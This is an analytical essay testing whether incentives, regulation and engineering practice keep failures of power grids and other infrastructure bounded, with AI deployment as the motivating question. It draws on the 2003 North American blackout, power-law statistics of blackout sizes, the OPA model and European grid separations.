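# The case that incentives and engineering practice keep infrastructure failures bounded

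## The claim, its parts and the terms it needs

Power grids, railways, air traffic control and cloud computing (renting computers and storage over the internet) fail often in small ways and occasionally in large ones. A storm brings down a line, or a faulty software update crashes a server. Usually the damage stays within a region, ends within hours or days and leaves most other services running. Some analysts attribute this record to the incentives and habits of the people in charge, because owners lose money when service stops, regulators set rules, and engineers expect things to break. This explanation has a new use now that companies are putting artificial intelligence (AI) into these systems. If incentives and engineering practice limit failures whatever the cause, they should also limit failures caused by AI.

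### Four premises and a conclusion

Written out, the argument runs like this.

1. Operators bear the cost of outages. A power company sells nothing through a dead line, so it pays to keep the line alive.
2. Regulators require redundancy, meaning spare equipment that takes over when something fails.
3. Engineers build systems to split apart safely, to carry on at reduced capacity and to return to the last version that worked.
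4. Serious incidents lead to hardening: lasting changes to equipment, rules or practice that prevent a repeat.

Therefore failures stay bounded.

The conclusion depends on further assumptions. Operators would have to lose roughly as much from a failure as everyone else does, but electricity customers often lose far more in a blackout than their supplier does. The spare equipment would have to cover the faults that actually occur. The repairs would have to stay in place after people forget the incident, and work for the next failure as well as the last one.

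### Bounded in what?

A failure can be limited in area, in duration or in the number of services it takes down, and it can easily be limited in one of these ways but not the others. On 7 May 2019 unknown attackers locked the city government of Baltimore out of most of its servers and demanded $80,000 in Bitcoin. *Governing Cascade Failures in Complex Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (Ruhl, 2020) describes what followed. City employees opened Gmail accounts to keep working, but Google's automatic checks froze the accounts because so many had come from one network. Property sales stopped because city records were unavailable. Residents could not pay property taxes, water bills or parking tickets. A month after the attack, just over a third of city employees had their computers and email back, and officials put the cost of restoring everything at more than $18 million.

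This failure covered a small area, one city, but it lasted a long time and hit many services.

A failure can also be brief but widespread. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* describes a 2019 outage at Salesforce, whose software many companies use to keep track of their customers, that stopped sales work across whole industries. It ended quickly and affected one kind of work, but it reached everywhere Salesforce had customers. The claim that failures stay bounded therefore means little until someone specifies the measure, such as area or duration. A defender who measures area will count Baltimore as a success, though a resident trying to sell a house there that May would have disagreed.

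### The engineering terms

Suppose three identical power lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, feed a city that draws 180. Each line carries 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the city still gets all its power. This system meets the N-1 rule, which requires a system to survive the loss of any single major component (N is the number of components in service).

If the city draws 240 megawatts, each line carries 80, which is within its limit, but the loss of one would push the other two to 120 each. Relays, the automatic switches that protect equipment from overload, would disconnect one of them, and the last line would then have to carry the full 240 and would trip as well. This is a cascade, in which the failure of one component overloads or disables others, which then bring down more. The N-1 rule guards only against the first loss. Even at 180 megawatts, two lines failing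 together would leave the third carrying nearly twice its limit.

A cascade stops if the network splits in the right place. Islanding means splitting a network into parts that keep running on their own, as when a paper mill with its own generator disconnects from a failing grid. Each island has to balance its supply and demand almost at once. An islanded town with 80 megawatts of generation and 100 megawatts of demand must cut off customers who use 20 megawatts or lose power entirely.

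Graceful degradation means continuing at reduced capacity instead of stopping altogether. A shop till that loses its connection to the bank but still accepts small card payments has degraded gracefully. Rollback means returning software or settings to the last version known to work, as when a developer reissues the old version of a phone app because the new one crashes. Its limits are easy to overlook. Manheim points out that companies scrap old equipment, that workers take their skills with them when they leave, and that old software often will not run on new operating systems or hardware. Going back can also break other systems that have come to depend on the new version.

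Common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly separate components for the same reason, and it makes redundancy less effective than it would be if failures were independent. If two backup pumps each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If one failure in ten comes from something the pumps share, such as a basement that floods, both fail roughly once in 1,000. Carmakers had a similar problem in 2011, when the Japanese tsunami shut down a pigment factory. They had tried to spread their supply risks, but all their metallic paint suppliers bought pigment from that factory. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms which found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers relied on the same supplier one step further back.

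### Who holds which part

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make most of this argument in an essay published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They treat AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They think market forces will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, and they want safety regulation to fill the gaps. The engineering methods they list include fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, circuit breakers that halt operations past a set threshold, redundancy, and designs that let people reverse what a machine has done. Their example of hardening is the new curbs on trading that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock-market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part.

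Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for the incentive premise comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the field; Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025; Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. These are only a few companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer the causal link between safety and success as their own judgement. They also give the counterexample of social media companies, which underinvested in safety without being corrected by the market or regulators, partly because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product. An outage is more like a car crash, because everyone can see it and investigators can usually trace its cause.

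Narayanan and Kapoor argue for policies that build resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb harm and keep its essential functions. They want the main defences downstream of AI models, at the points where harm would occur. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, so the useful protection belongs in email filters, browsers and operating systems. By the same reasoning, a grid operator should harden the grid rather than rely on every model that might touch it behaving well. They expect AI to spread slowly in safety-critical fields, which would give such defences time to develop. They allow one large exception to the incentive premise, a company so big that its eventual bankruptcy is no comfort because "it might take down civilization with it". Their remedy is to prevent that concentration.

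Brian Jackson of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, agrees with part of this, but for quite different reasons. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he expects damaging AI incidents to become a permanent feature of economic life. He refers to scenarios that he and David Frelinger worked out in 2025, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more, and places all of them "well below the threshold of a national or global catastrophe". This bound is much looser than the ones above, since a week-long blackout across several states could still fall within it.

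Jackson argues that the damage from any single incident is limited, but he sets no limit on the total from all incidents. He argues that enough incidents could wipe out the benefits of AI, and two of his four hypothetical futures end in net cost, with damage spreading from the firms that caused it to other firms. He advises infrastructure operators to keep ways of restoring service without AI, including manual operation, and admits that these cost money to maintain alongside the automation.

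Jackson and Frelinger built their scenarios by analogy with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, so the scenarios' upper limit comes partly from the historical record. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They think it is especially damaging for advanced AI, where analysts have not even imagined many of the possible harms. Jackson sets the extreme scenarios aside to study the middle ones, but says that nobody should take this as a reason to ignore the extremes. The same caution applies to any list of past outages, even a long one.

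### Perrow and the reply from aircraft carriers

Jackson takes his pessimism about frequency from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* appeared in 1984, five years after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow described some systems as interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. He called systems tightly coupled if their processes run fast and with little slack, and operators cannot easily stop them or isolate failed parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department stays there. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow concluded that such systems will have accidents that no safety device prevents. He called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system fits together.

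The mechanism is a direct objection to hardening. In Perrow's illustration, two small faults coincide in a way no designer thought of, starting a fire and silencing the fire alarm. The designers respond by adding another alarm and a fire suppressor, but these new parts can interact with the old ones in new ways. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that the builders had added for safety broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

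Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept this as a criticism of redundancy but reject it as a criticism of safety engineering in general. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling, and none of these adds complexity. They also don't have to foresee every accident to limit its consequences. For example, a ship carries lifeboats whatever might sink it. I find this persuasive against Perrow's broadest conclusion, and it divides the four premises.

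Perrow's objection can be raised against rules that require more spare equipment, but it largely doesn't apply to designs that let a network split into islands, because those designs reduce coupling.

Perrow's theory is also compatible with the conclusion that failures stay bounded, because an inevitable accident can still be confined to one plant. The theory counts against that conclusion only where plants, regions or services are tightly coupled to one another.

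A group of researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, answered Perrow by studying hazardous organisations with few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their cases included two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the management of utility grids. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes carrier crews whose performance did not fit the prevailing view that most hazardous organisations will eventually fail spectacularly. In the group's account, people do much to contain failures. The group credited agreement on safety as a goal, a culture that combines central control with local initiative, constant learning from small mishaps, and redundancy.

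Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases answer Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it: controllers work in separate sectors, hand aircraft over under strict rules and keep enough distance between planes to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights. Dulac and colleagues also quote La Porte's own description of organisations with nearly complete technical knowledge of their work, which is the opposite of interactive complexity. But the carrier study fits that description poorly, because Rochlin and colleagues wrote that flight operations had become so complex that no one, on or off the ship, could know the content and sequence of every task. It is harder to answer the narrower objection that the original studies covered subunits such as flight operations, which need not represent the whole organisation.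 *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, acknowledges this limit. The success of a control room is therefore weaker evidence about a continental network than about other control rooms.

### Manheim's fragile world

David Manheim moves the argument from single systems to whole societies. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He starts with a simple model. If a system needs all of its $N$ parts, and part $i$ fails independently with probability $F_i$, the chance that the system fails is

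$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1 - F_i).$$

If a system needs all 20 of its parts and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the system has about an 18 per cent chance of failure. This calculation doesn't apply to a system that meets the N-1 rule, because it can lose any one part and keep working. Manheim grants that modern computer networks are robust because their designers made them so. But designers build in tolerance for the faults they expect and then trim spare capacity to save money, which leaves little to absorb unexpected faults.

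He also argues on economic grounds that a firm will stop spending on safety before society would want it to, because it can lose no more than its own existence, while its failure may do much greater harm to others. Resilience is a public good, like clean air, and markets undersupply it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that regulation exists to correct this. The remaining disagreement is whether regulators can see fragility caused by dependencies between firms. The carmakers, for example, failed to see that their paint suppliers depended on the pigment factory.

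Manheim's most awkward point for the defenders is that moderate investment in safety, including repairs, makes failures rarer without removing the underlying risk. He argues that systems grow more complex and more connected during the years without major failures, so the next failure is larger. Both Manheim and believers in hardening would therefore predict a decade without a major blackout. Manheim does not claim to have measured any of this, and he thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. He also lists conditions that would refute his hypothesis, including a shift towards technologies that favour robustness in every critical field, or better methods of finding weak points before they fail.

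### What to ask of an actual failure

A good record fits both views, so most of the evidence comes from how each failure was contained, whether by design, people or luck. A relay that disconnected the right line at the right moment counts as design. An operator who noticed a wrong reading and cut the load counts as people. A mild evening with low demand counts as luck. An event that would have been far larger on a hot afternoon is a near miss, which counts against the claim even if most customers kept their power.

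The other question is whether containment depended on human operators or on slow change, because AI could remove either. Manheim, following the defence analyst Richard Danzig, expects competition to push people out of controlling automated systems, and the skills that the carrier researchers admired would be lost with them. Slow change protects less visibly. When organisations replace equipment and software over years, people have time to notice a fault in one place before it is present everywhere.

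## The 2003 North American blackout and whether new rules made large blackouts rarer

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimated that the blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

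The blackout led the United States to make voluntary reliability rules binding, so it is a good test of hardening. If the fourth premise is right, large blackouts should have become rarer after 2003. They should also have been getting rarer before then, because earlier blackouts had led to repairs too.

### Two hours in Ohio

The blackout began on the grid that FirstEnergy ran around Cleveland and Akron. The day was hot but not exceptional. Demand in the company's Ohio area reached 12,165 megawatts, below the 13,299 the grid had carried in the past. Investigators later modelled the grid's condition at 15:05 and found that it met the N-1 rule, meaning it could have survived any one of more than 800 separate failures.

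By then FirstEnergy's operators had been without alarms for most of an hour. Shortly after 14:14, the software that alerted them to changes on the grid stalled while processing one alarm and produced no more. Unprocessed data piled up, and at 14:41 the server running the software failed. A backup server took over as designed, but the stalled program moved to it with everything else, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure, because the same software fault disabled both servers.

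The failing servers automatically paged the company's computer staff, who restarted the main one at 15:08. They saw that it was running but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again. The alarms were still frozen, and the operators, who did not know this, took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, had called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly switched off, FirstEnergy's operator had no record of it and dismissed the report. The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, was also little help, because its computer model of the grid lacked the status of one line in another utility's area and gave no usable results until 15:41.

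Between 15:05 and 15:42 FirstEnergy lost three major transmission lines because trees had grown into space that the company should have kept clear. The lines were carrying only 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings when they failed, so the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force rejected the common explanation that overloaded lines had sagged into the branches. A tree-trimming crew working three spans away saw the second contact. FirstEnergy cleared its lines on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry, but the Task Force's consultants concluded that the normal practice was not good enough.

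The N-1 rule is weak when line failures share a cause, as FirstEnergy's three did, because it treats them as separate events. The rule gave operators 30 minutes after losing a line to readjust the grid so that it could survive another loss. FirstEnergy's second line failed 26 minutes after the first, and the third failed less than ten minutes after that. Operators with working alarms would have had a much better chance, but they could have followed the rule and still been caught halfway through the readjustment.

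Power that had used the three lines moved onto smaller ones, which began to fail. One large line, Sammis-Star, was soon carrying about a fifth more than its rating. Investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have relieved it and could have averted the blackout. That was more than a fifth of the area's demand, but only about 2 per cent of what the blackout cut off. FirstEnergy had no equipment to do this automatically, its operators did not try to do it by hand, and Sammis-Star switched off at 16:05:57.

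### Seven minutes

The cascade that followed spread partly because of the relays that protect power lines. The usual type divides the voltage on a line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the relay disconnects the line when the result is low. But a healthy line carrying far too much power in a weakened grid can give the same low reading. On 14 August, many relays disconnected lines that had no fault, which pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

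Before the collapse, electricity flowed through Ohio from the south and west towards Michigan and Ontario. When those routes failed, it surged the other way round Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, and overloaded the lines there too. At 16:10:45 the Northeast separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of North America east of the Rocky Mountains. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

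The separation also stopped the blackout from spreading south and west. Long lines in Pennsylvania with few connections to the surrounding network tripped quickly and cut off the failing region without any operator action. The rest of the interconnection was left with about 3,700 megawatts more generation than it needed, which it absorbed without serious trouble. Québec escaped almost entirely because it connects to its neighbours through direct-current links, which do not easily pass on such disturbances. Operators in the mid-Atlantic states, New York and New England had also raised voltages that day in expectation of heavy afternoon demand, and this gave their grids some reserve when the swings began.

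The separated region had too little generation to meet demand. Relays disconnected 10,648 megawatts of load in New York and 7,800 in Ontario. Most of New England and the Canadian Maritime Provinces balanced supply with demand and kept running as an island, as did part of western New York with a small piece of Ontario. Most of the remaining area lost power. Protective systems had shut down many power plants before load shedding could restore the balance, some in conditions that did not endanger the plants' equipment.

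By the test set out earlier, design contained this failure only in a loose sense. Engineers had set the relays to protect lines and generators from damage. The Task Force found that nobody had coordinated the settings to limit a cascade, or had intended to. The blackout ended where the long lines happened to be. People had an hour in which they could have prevented the cascade, but the Task Force concluded that a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started".

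### Promises before 2003 and rules after it

Much of the load shedding that day came from safeguards adopted after an earlier blackout. In November 1965 a cascade cut off power to about 30 million people in the Northeast. Utilities there then adopted relays that shed load automatically when the grid's frequency falls, and required that operators be able to shed load by hand within ten minutes. The industry also founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write common standards. After the New York City blackout of July 1977, investigators criticised the utility's operators for shedding load too late and called for better training.

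The relays were still in place 38 years later and they operated, which is evidence that hardening can last. But a lasting repair may not be enough, because nobody had matched the protection settings at the surrounding power plants to the relays. The improvements in training had not lasted as well. FirstEnergy had not adequately trained its operators for emergencies and had no effective programme for shedding load by hand.

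NERC's standards were voluntary in 2003. Its members voted on them, and it could not punish anyone who ignored them. It identified seven violations connected with the blackout, four of them by FirstEnergy. It had no standard for keeping trees away from lines and no effective way of checking whether companies had acted on the recommendations of earlier investigations. The second premise in the argument for bounded failures, that regulators require redundancy, was therefore only half true of the American grid, because companies could disregard the requirement.

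The Task Force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) lists others, including better training and certification for operators and funding that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversaw. This time there was a follow-up, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006), which assessed how far governments and the industry had carried out each recommendation.

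By then Congress had passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which provided for a single organisation to write and enforce reliability standards under federal supervision. NERC took on that role, and its standards became binding in the United States in 2007, with fines for companies that break them. The standards include minimum distances between trees and transmission lines, training requirements for operators, and the N-1 rule, which applies to both planning and daily operation.

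Each of these rules addresses a failure in Ohio. The tree rule is probably the most valuable, because it removes a cause shared by three line failures. The binding N-1 rule adds less than it seems to, because the grid met that standard at 15:05. It did, however, mean that a company could now be fined for failing to restore the margin after the first loss.

### Counting blackouts

In *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009), Hines, Apt and Talukdar tested whether earlier rounds of repair had made large blackouts rarer, using the reports that utilities sent to NERC from 1984 to 2006. Several companies often reported the same event, so they merged duplicates, which reduced 933 reports to 856 events. They removed voltage reductions and appeals to customers to use less power, because neither normally cuts anyone off. They then concentrated on blackouts of at least 300 megawatts or 50,000 customers,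 because federal rules required utilities to report these and reporting of smaller ones was patchy.

A grid that serves more people will produce bigger blackouts even if it is no less reliable. To correct for this, Hines and colleagues scaled every event to demand in 2000, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A 300-megawatt blackout in 1984 counts as 498 megawatts on this scale, and one in 2006 counts as 279. The adjustment enlarges old blackouts and shrinks recent ones, which makes it easier to find that blackouts had become rarer.

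Hines and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that large blackouts had become less frequent. The median number of blackouts above 300 scaled megawatts was 11 a year from 1984 to 1995 and 17 a year from 1996 to 2006. Without those caused by hurricanes, ice storms, earthquakes and tornadoes, the medians were 9 and 13. They did not conclude that the grid was getting worse, because utilities may have become more diligent about reporting. But if large blackouts did become less frequent, increased reporting must have masked a substantial decline. That is possible near the 300-megawatt threshold but much less likely for the biggest blackouts, which everyone notices.

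The very largest blackouts are too few to show a trend. But after four decades of new relays, standards and computers, the Northeast had a blackout in 2003 that was almost as large, relative to demand, as the one in 1965. Scaled for growth in demand, the 1965 blackout comes to 64,000 megawatts. NERC recorded the 2003 blackout at 57,669 megawatts, a little below the Task Force's figure.

Defenders of hardening can fairly reply that the grid was under more strain in 2003 than in 1965, because it carried more power over longer distances for a competitive market. Without the repairs, blackouts might have become much more common. Blackout records alone cannot rule this out, because they do not show how an unrepaired grid would have performed. But the claim is then that hardening kept pace with rising strain, which is weaker than the claim that each disaster leaves the grid safer than before.

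### Sizes without a typical value

The same records show something about size that matters more to the claim of bounded failure than the yearly count does. Most engineering quantities cluster around an average, and values many times the average almost never occur. Blackout sizes do not behave like this. Above a certain size, the chance that a blackout exceeds $x$ megawatts falls roughly as a power of $x$:

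$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $x_{\min}$ is the size at which the pattern begins, and the exponent $\alpha$ measures how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Statisticians call this pattern a power law, and a distribution whose extreme events become rarer this slowly has a heavy tail.

If $x_{\min}$ is 1,000 megawatts and $\alpha$ is 1, the chance of a blackout at least as large as a given size halves each time that size doubles. With an exponential tail that also starts at 1,000 megawatts and halves by 2,000, the chance halves again with every further 1,000 megawatts.

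| Size exceeded (megawatts) | Power law, exponent 1 | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 512 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 60 | about 1 in 600,000,000,000,000,000 |

An exponential tail and a power law are hard to tell apart using only data on ordinary blackouts. If blackout sizes follow the exponential tail, a blackout as large as the one in 2003 would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe, but if they follow the power law, one in every 60 blackouts above 1,000 megawatts would be that large.

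The consequence for risk follows from a short calculation. Suppose a blackout's cost is proportional to its size, and measure risk as probability multiplied by cost. With an exponent of 1 the chance of exceeding $x$ is $c/x$, where $c$ is a constant, so the probability density is $c/x^{2}$. The expected cost from blackouts between size $a$ and size $10a$ is

$$\int_{a}^{10a} x\cdot\frac{c}{x^{2}}\,dx = c\ln 10,$$

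and $a$ has dropped out. Every tenfold range of size carries the same risk. Of 100 blackouts above 1,000 megawatts, about 90 will be smaller than 10,000 and about 9 will lie between 10,000 and 100,000, and those 9 together will do as much damage as the 90. With the exponential tail in the table, everything above 10,000 megawatts contributes less than 1 per cent of the total cost.

Estimates of the exponent fall on both sides of 1. Hines and colleagues estimated 1.2, give or take 0.1, for blackouts above roughly 1,000 megawatts. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, used 22 years of the same records and treated the main grids separately. By the more rigorous of their two methods, the exponent for lost power was 0.98 in the Western Interconnection and 0.82 in the Eastern. The Eastern figure is less reliable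 because the power law fitted those data poorly, which Carreras and colleagues attributed to a shortage of large events.

These differences affect how much of the risk comes from large blackouts. With an exponent of 1.2 and costs proportional to size, each tenfold range of blackout size carries only 63 per cent of the risk of the range below it. Carreras and colleagues assumed that costs grow faster than size, as size to the power 1.5, because larger blackouts last longer. With that assumption and an exponent of 1, each tenfold range carries about three times the risk of the one below. On their estimate for the West, blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carried more than ten times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000.

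Hines and colleagues, however, had looked for a link between size and duration and found none. Both groups admit that the records of duration are poor. If duration doesn't depend on size, it is better to make the simpler assumption that cost is proportional to size. On that assumption, Carreras and colleagues put the risk from large Western blackouts at a little under three times that from medium ones, so large blackouts still matter more, though by a smaller margin. That conclusion would also hold despite some errors in the data, which are not trivial. The largest Western blackout is 12,500 megawatts in the list that Hines and colleagues published and 30,390 in the corrected data of Carreras and colleagues.

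### The hundred-year blackout

Planners of flood defences often work with the hundred-year flood, the level that has a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded in any year. Hines and colleagues applied the idea to electricity. They counted 5.3 blackouts above 1,000 megawatts in an average year, or 530 in a century. The hundred-year blackout is roughly the size that one in 530 exceeds:

$$1{,}000 \times 530^{1/1.2} \approx 186{,}000 \text{ megawatts}.$$

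That figure is three times the size of the 2003 blackout and about a quarter of peak demand in the continental United States in 2000. It depends heavily on the exponent. Hines and colleagues note that using 1.15 instead of 1.2 raises it to 233,000 megawatts. Across their full margin of error, it ranges from about 300,000 megawatts with an exponent of 1.1 to about 125,000 with an exponent of 1.3.

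It is also an extrapolation far beyond anything on record, and the power law must end somewhere, because a blackout can't be larger than the grid. Carreras and colleagues observe that no blackout has ever taken down all or nearly all of a North American interconnection. They do not count this as evidence of safety, because the record can't be used to tell whether such an event is practically impossible or just so rare that it hasn't happened yet. In their theoretical models, the chance of the very largest blackouts falls exponentially if each failure triggers few others on average, but remains high enough to worry about if each triggers more.

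The history of North American blackouts shows no size at which they typically stop, and this is the most important gap in the evidence for bounded failure. Any upper limit has to come from the layout of the grid, such as the direct-current links around Québec or the gaps between interconnections.

### Why repairs might not add up

Carreras, Newman, Dobson and colleagues have an explanation for the power law that, if correct, would also explain why repairs fail to make blackouts rarer. It comes from OPA, a simulation named after the institutions that developed it: Oak Ridge National Laboratory, PSERC (a university research centre on power systems) and the University of Alaska.

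On each simulated day, the model varies demand a little and removes some lines at random. It then recalculates how power flows through the remaining lines. Any line that is now overloaded fails with a set probability, and the calculation repeats until the failures stop. If customers have lost power, the day counts as a blackout. Demand grows slowly over simulated years, and after each blackout the model adds capacity to the lines that were overloaded.

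If the model starts with plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare and prompt few upgrades, so growing demand uses up the spare capacity. If it starts with the lines nearly full, frequent blackouts prompt upgrades that relieve the strain. In both cases the grid moves towards a state close to its limit, a process physicists call self-organised criticality. In that state, a small fault usually stays small but occasionally becomes enormous, and blackout sizes follow a power law.

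In the OPA model, each upgrade strengthens the part that failed, but growing demand then uses the added strength. In the long run, the grid carries more electricity and has about as many blackouts as before. Carreras and colleagues also report, from earlier work, that measures to prevent small blackouts can make large ones more likely, sometimes after a delay. Manheim's argument about fragility has the same form, but OPA provides a mechanism that others can test.

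One such test uses the order in which blackouts occurred. If blackouts change the grid and the changes persist, the timing and size of blackouts long ago should be related to those of blackouts today. The Hurst exponent measures this relationship. A value of 0.5 means no long-term connection, and higher values mean that bad periods tend to follow other bad periods. For lost power, Carreras and colleagues found 0.60 in the Eastern Interconnection, which suggests a mild connection, and 0.46 in the Western, which suggests very little. These results are consistent with OPA but are only weak evidence for it, because a gradual change in reporting could also produce a mild connection.

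In 2020 the mathematicians Tommaso Nesti, Fiona Sloothaak and Bert Zwart argued in *Physical Review Letters* that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do, a rival explanation that doesn't involve upgrades or critical points. In many countries the number of cities above a given population is roughly inversely proportional to that population. If a cascade splits the grid and leaves a city without enough generation, the size of the blackout depends mainly on the size of the city. The heavy tail in city sizes then produces one in blackout sizes, however much spare capacity the grid has.

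The 2003 blackout fits this explanation poorly, because Cleveland, Detroit, Toronto and New York all lost power and no single city accounted for most of the loss. But one event isn't enough to choose between two statistical theories, and both processes may be at work.

The two explanations have different implications for hardening. If city sizes are responsible, better maintenance could make all blackouts rarer for good while leaving their relative sizes unchanged, whereas if OPA is right, an improvement lasts only until demand catches up. But OPA assumes that investment mostly follows blackouts. A binding standard could require a utility to keep its spare capacity even after a decade in which nothing has gone wrong, which would interrupt the process that drives the model towards its limit. The 2007 rules might therefore succeed where the repairs after 1965 and 1977 did not, because of enforcement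 more than any particular technical requirement.

### The record since 2007

Both sets of records end in 2006, a year before the standards became binding, so they are evidence about voluntary hardening but not about the rules that replaced it.

The most obvious evidence from later years that the new rules worked is that North America has not had another blackout as large as that of 2003, but this evidence is weak. With an exponent of 1.2 and 5.3 blackouts a year above 1,000 megawatts, a blackout that large should occur about once in 25 years. If the rules had changed nothing, the chance of seeing none in the 18 and a half years from mid-2007 to the end of 2025 would be about 47 per cent. If they had halved the risk, it would be about 69 per cent. Someone who began with even odds between these two possibilities should now be about 60 per cent confident that the rules halved the risk.

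Recent editions of NERC's annual State of Reliability assessment are encouraging about transmission, the part of the grid that failed in Ohio. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) reports that transmission outages had become shorter and less severe, and that operators were restoring service faster. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), the next edition found that the grid remained reliable through 2025, with measurable improvements, but that new risks were reducing the margin for error and raising the potential for serious events.

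Power plants are part of the reason. Utility Dive (2026) reports from the same assessment that breakdowns and other forced outages made 9.2 per cent of conventional generating capacity unavailable in 2025, a figure that had rarely exceeded 8 per cent in the past. Coal and combined-cycle gas plants accounted for most of the increase, and operators' available reserves were shrinking. Robb (2026), testifying to Congress for NERC in March, said that demand was growing faster than supply. He described strong results on many operating measures, but also close calls such as Winter Storm Fern.

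This combination of better lines, growing demand and a thinner margin is roughly what the OPA model predicts. The same pattern would also appear if the rules had worked on the problems they address while problems they don't cover grew. Rules about trees don't make an ageing coal plant more reliable. They also didn't prevent the Texas grid from failing in the winter cold in 2011 and 2021, and the data centres that prompted a NERC alert in 2026 are a newer source of strain.

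The assessments are further limited as evidence because NERC enforces the standards and is therefore reporting on its own success. Yearly severity figures are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Carreras and colleagues showed this by drawing repeated samples from the Western records. The true average size of a blackout above 100 megawatts was about 1,500 megawatts, but the average for a single year came within 500 megawatts of that only 15 per cent of the time. In most years it was far too low because there was no very large blackout. Even ten-year averages came that close only slightly more than half the time, so several good years in a row are normal even when a grid's risk hasn't changed.

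A better test would repeat Hines and colleagues' count for blackouts above 1,000 megawatts since 2007. At the old rate there should have been about 98 by the end of 2025. If the rules had halved the rate, there would be about 49, a difference too large to put down to chance. The count would have to separate storms from cascades, since storms caused ten of the fifteen largest blackouts between 1984 and 2006 and reliability standards don't prevent storms. It could then show whether binding rules had made ordinary large cascades rarer. Extending that result to blackouts as large as the one in 2003 would require assuming that the rules reduced cascades of every size in the same proportion, and the OPA model gives reason to doubt that assumption.

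## European grid separations in 2006 and 2021

In August 2003, part of the North American grid separated from the rest, and most of that part lost power. The continental European grid has also split, with much better results. On 4 November 2006 it split into three pieces and more than 15 million households lost power, but operators restored normal operation within two hours. On 8 January 2021 it split into two pieces, and very few customers lost power apart from factories that had agreed in advance to be disconnected. Much of the improvement came from easier conditions on the day, rather than from the many rules that grid companies and the European Union had rewritten since 2006.

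### How a grid survives by breaking apart

A grid stores almost no electricity, so power stations have to produce what customers use at every moment. The generators of conventional power stations across continental Europe turn in step and produce alternating current at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down together, and the frequency falls. If customers draw less, the machines speed up and the frequency rises. Operators can therefore tell from the frequency whether production matches use.

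The speed of the change depends on the size of the imbalance and on the energy in the machines:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{\Delta P}{S} \times \frac{f_0}{2H}.$$

Here $\Delta P$ is generation minus demand, $S$ is the capacity of the running generators, and $f_0$ is the normal frequency. The inertia constant $H$ is the energy stored in the spinning machines divided by $S$. It is measured in seconds and gives the time the machines could deliver full power from their motion alone.

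Suppose a region suddenly loses imports worth 10 per cent of its running capacity, and $H$ is 5 seconds. The frequency falls at 0.1 × 50 ÷ 10 = 0.5 Hz per second. It reaches 49 Hz after two seconds, before anyone in a control room could act. The formula describes only the first moments, because generators soon release reserves and motors use less power as they slow.

A split usually begins like the cascade in Ohio, with relays disconnecting overloaded lines and the power moving onto others. When too few lines remain, the regions they connect can no longer stay in step. The voltage between the regions collapses, and the relays respond as they would to a short circuit, disconnecting the remaining lines. This protects the equipment, because machines that stay connected while out of step exert damaging forces on one another.

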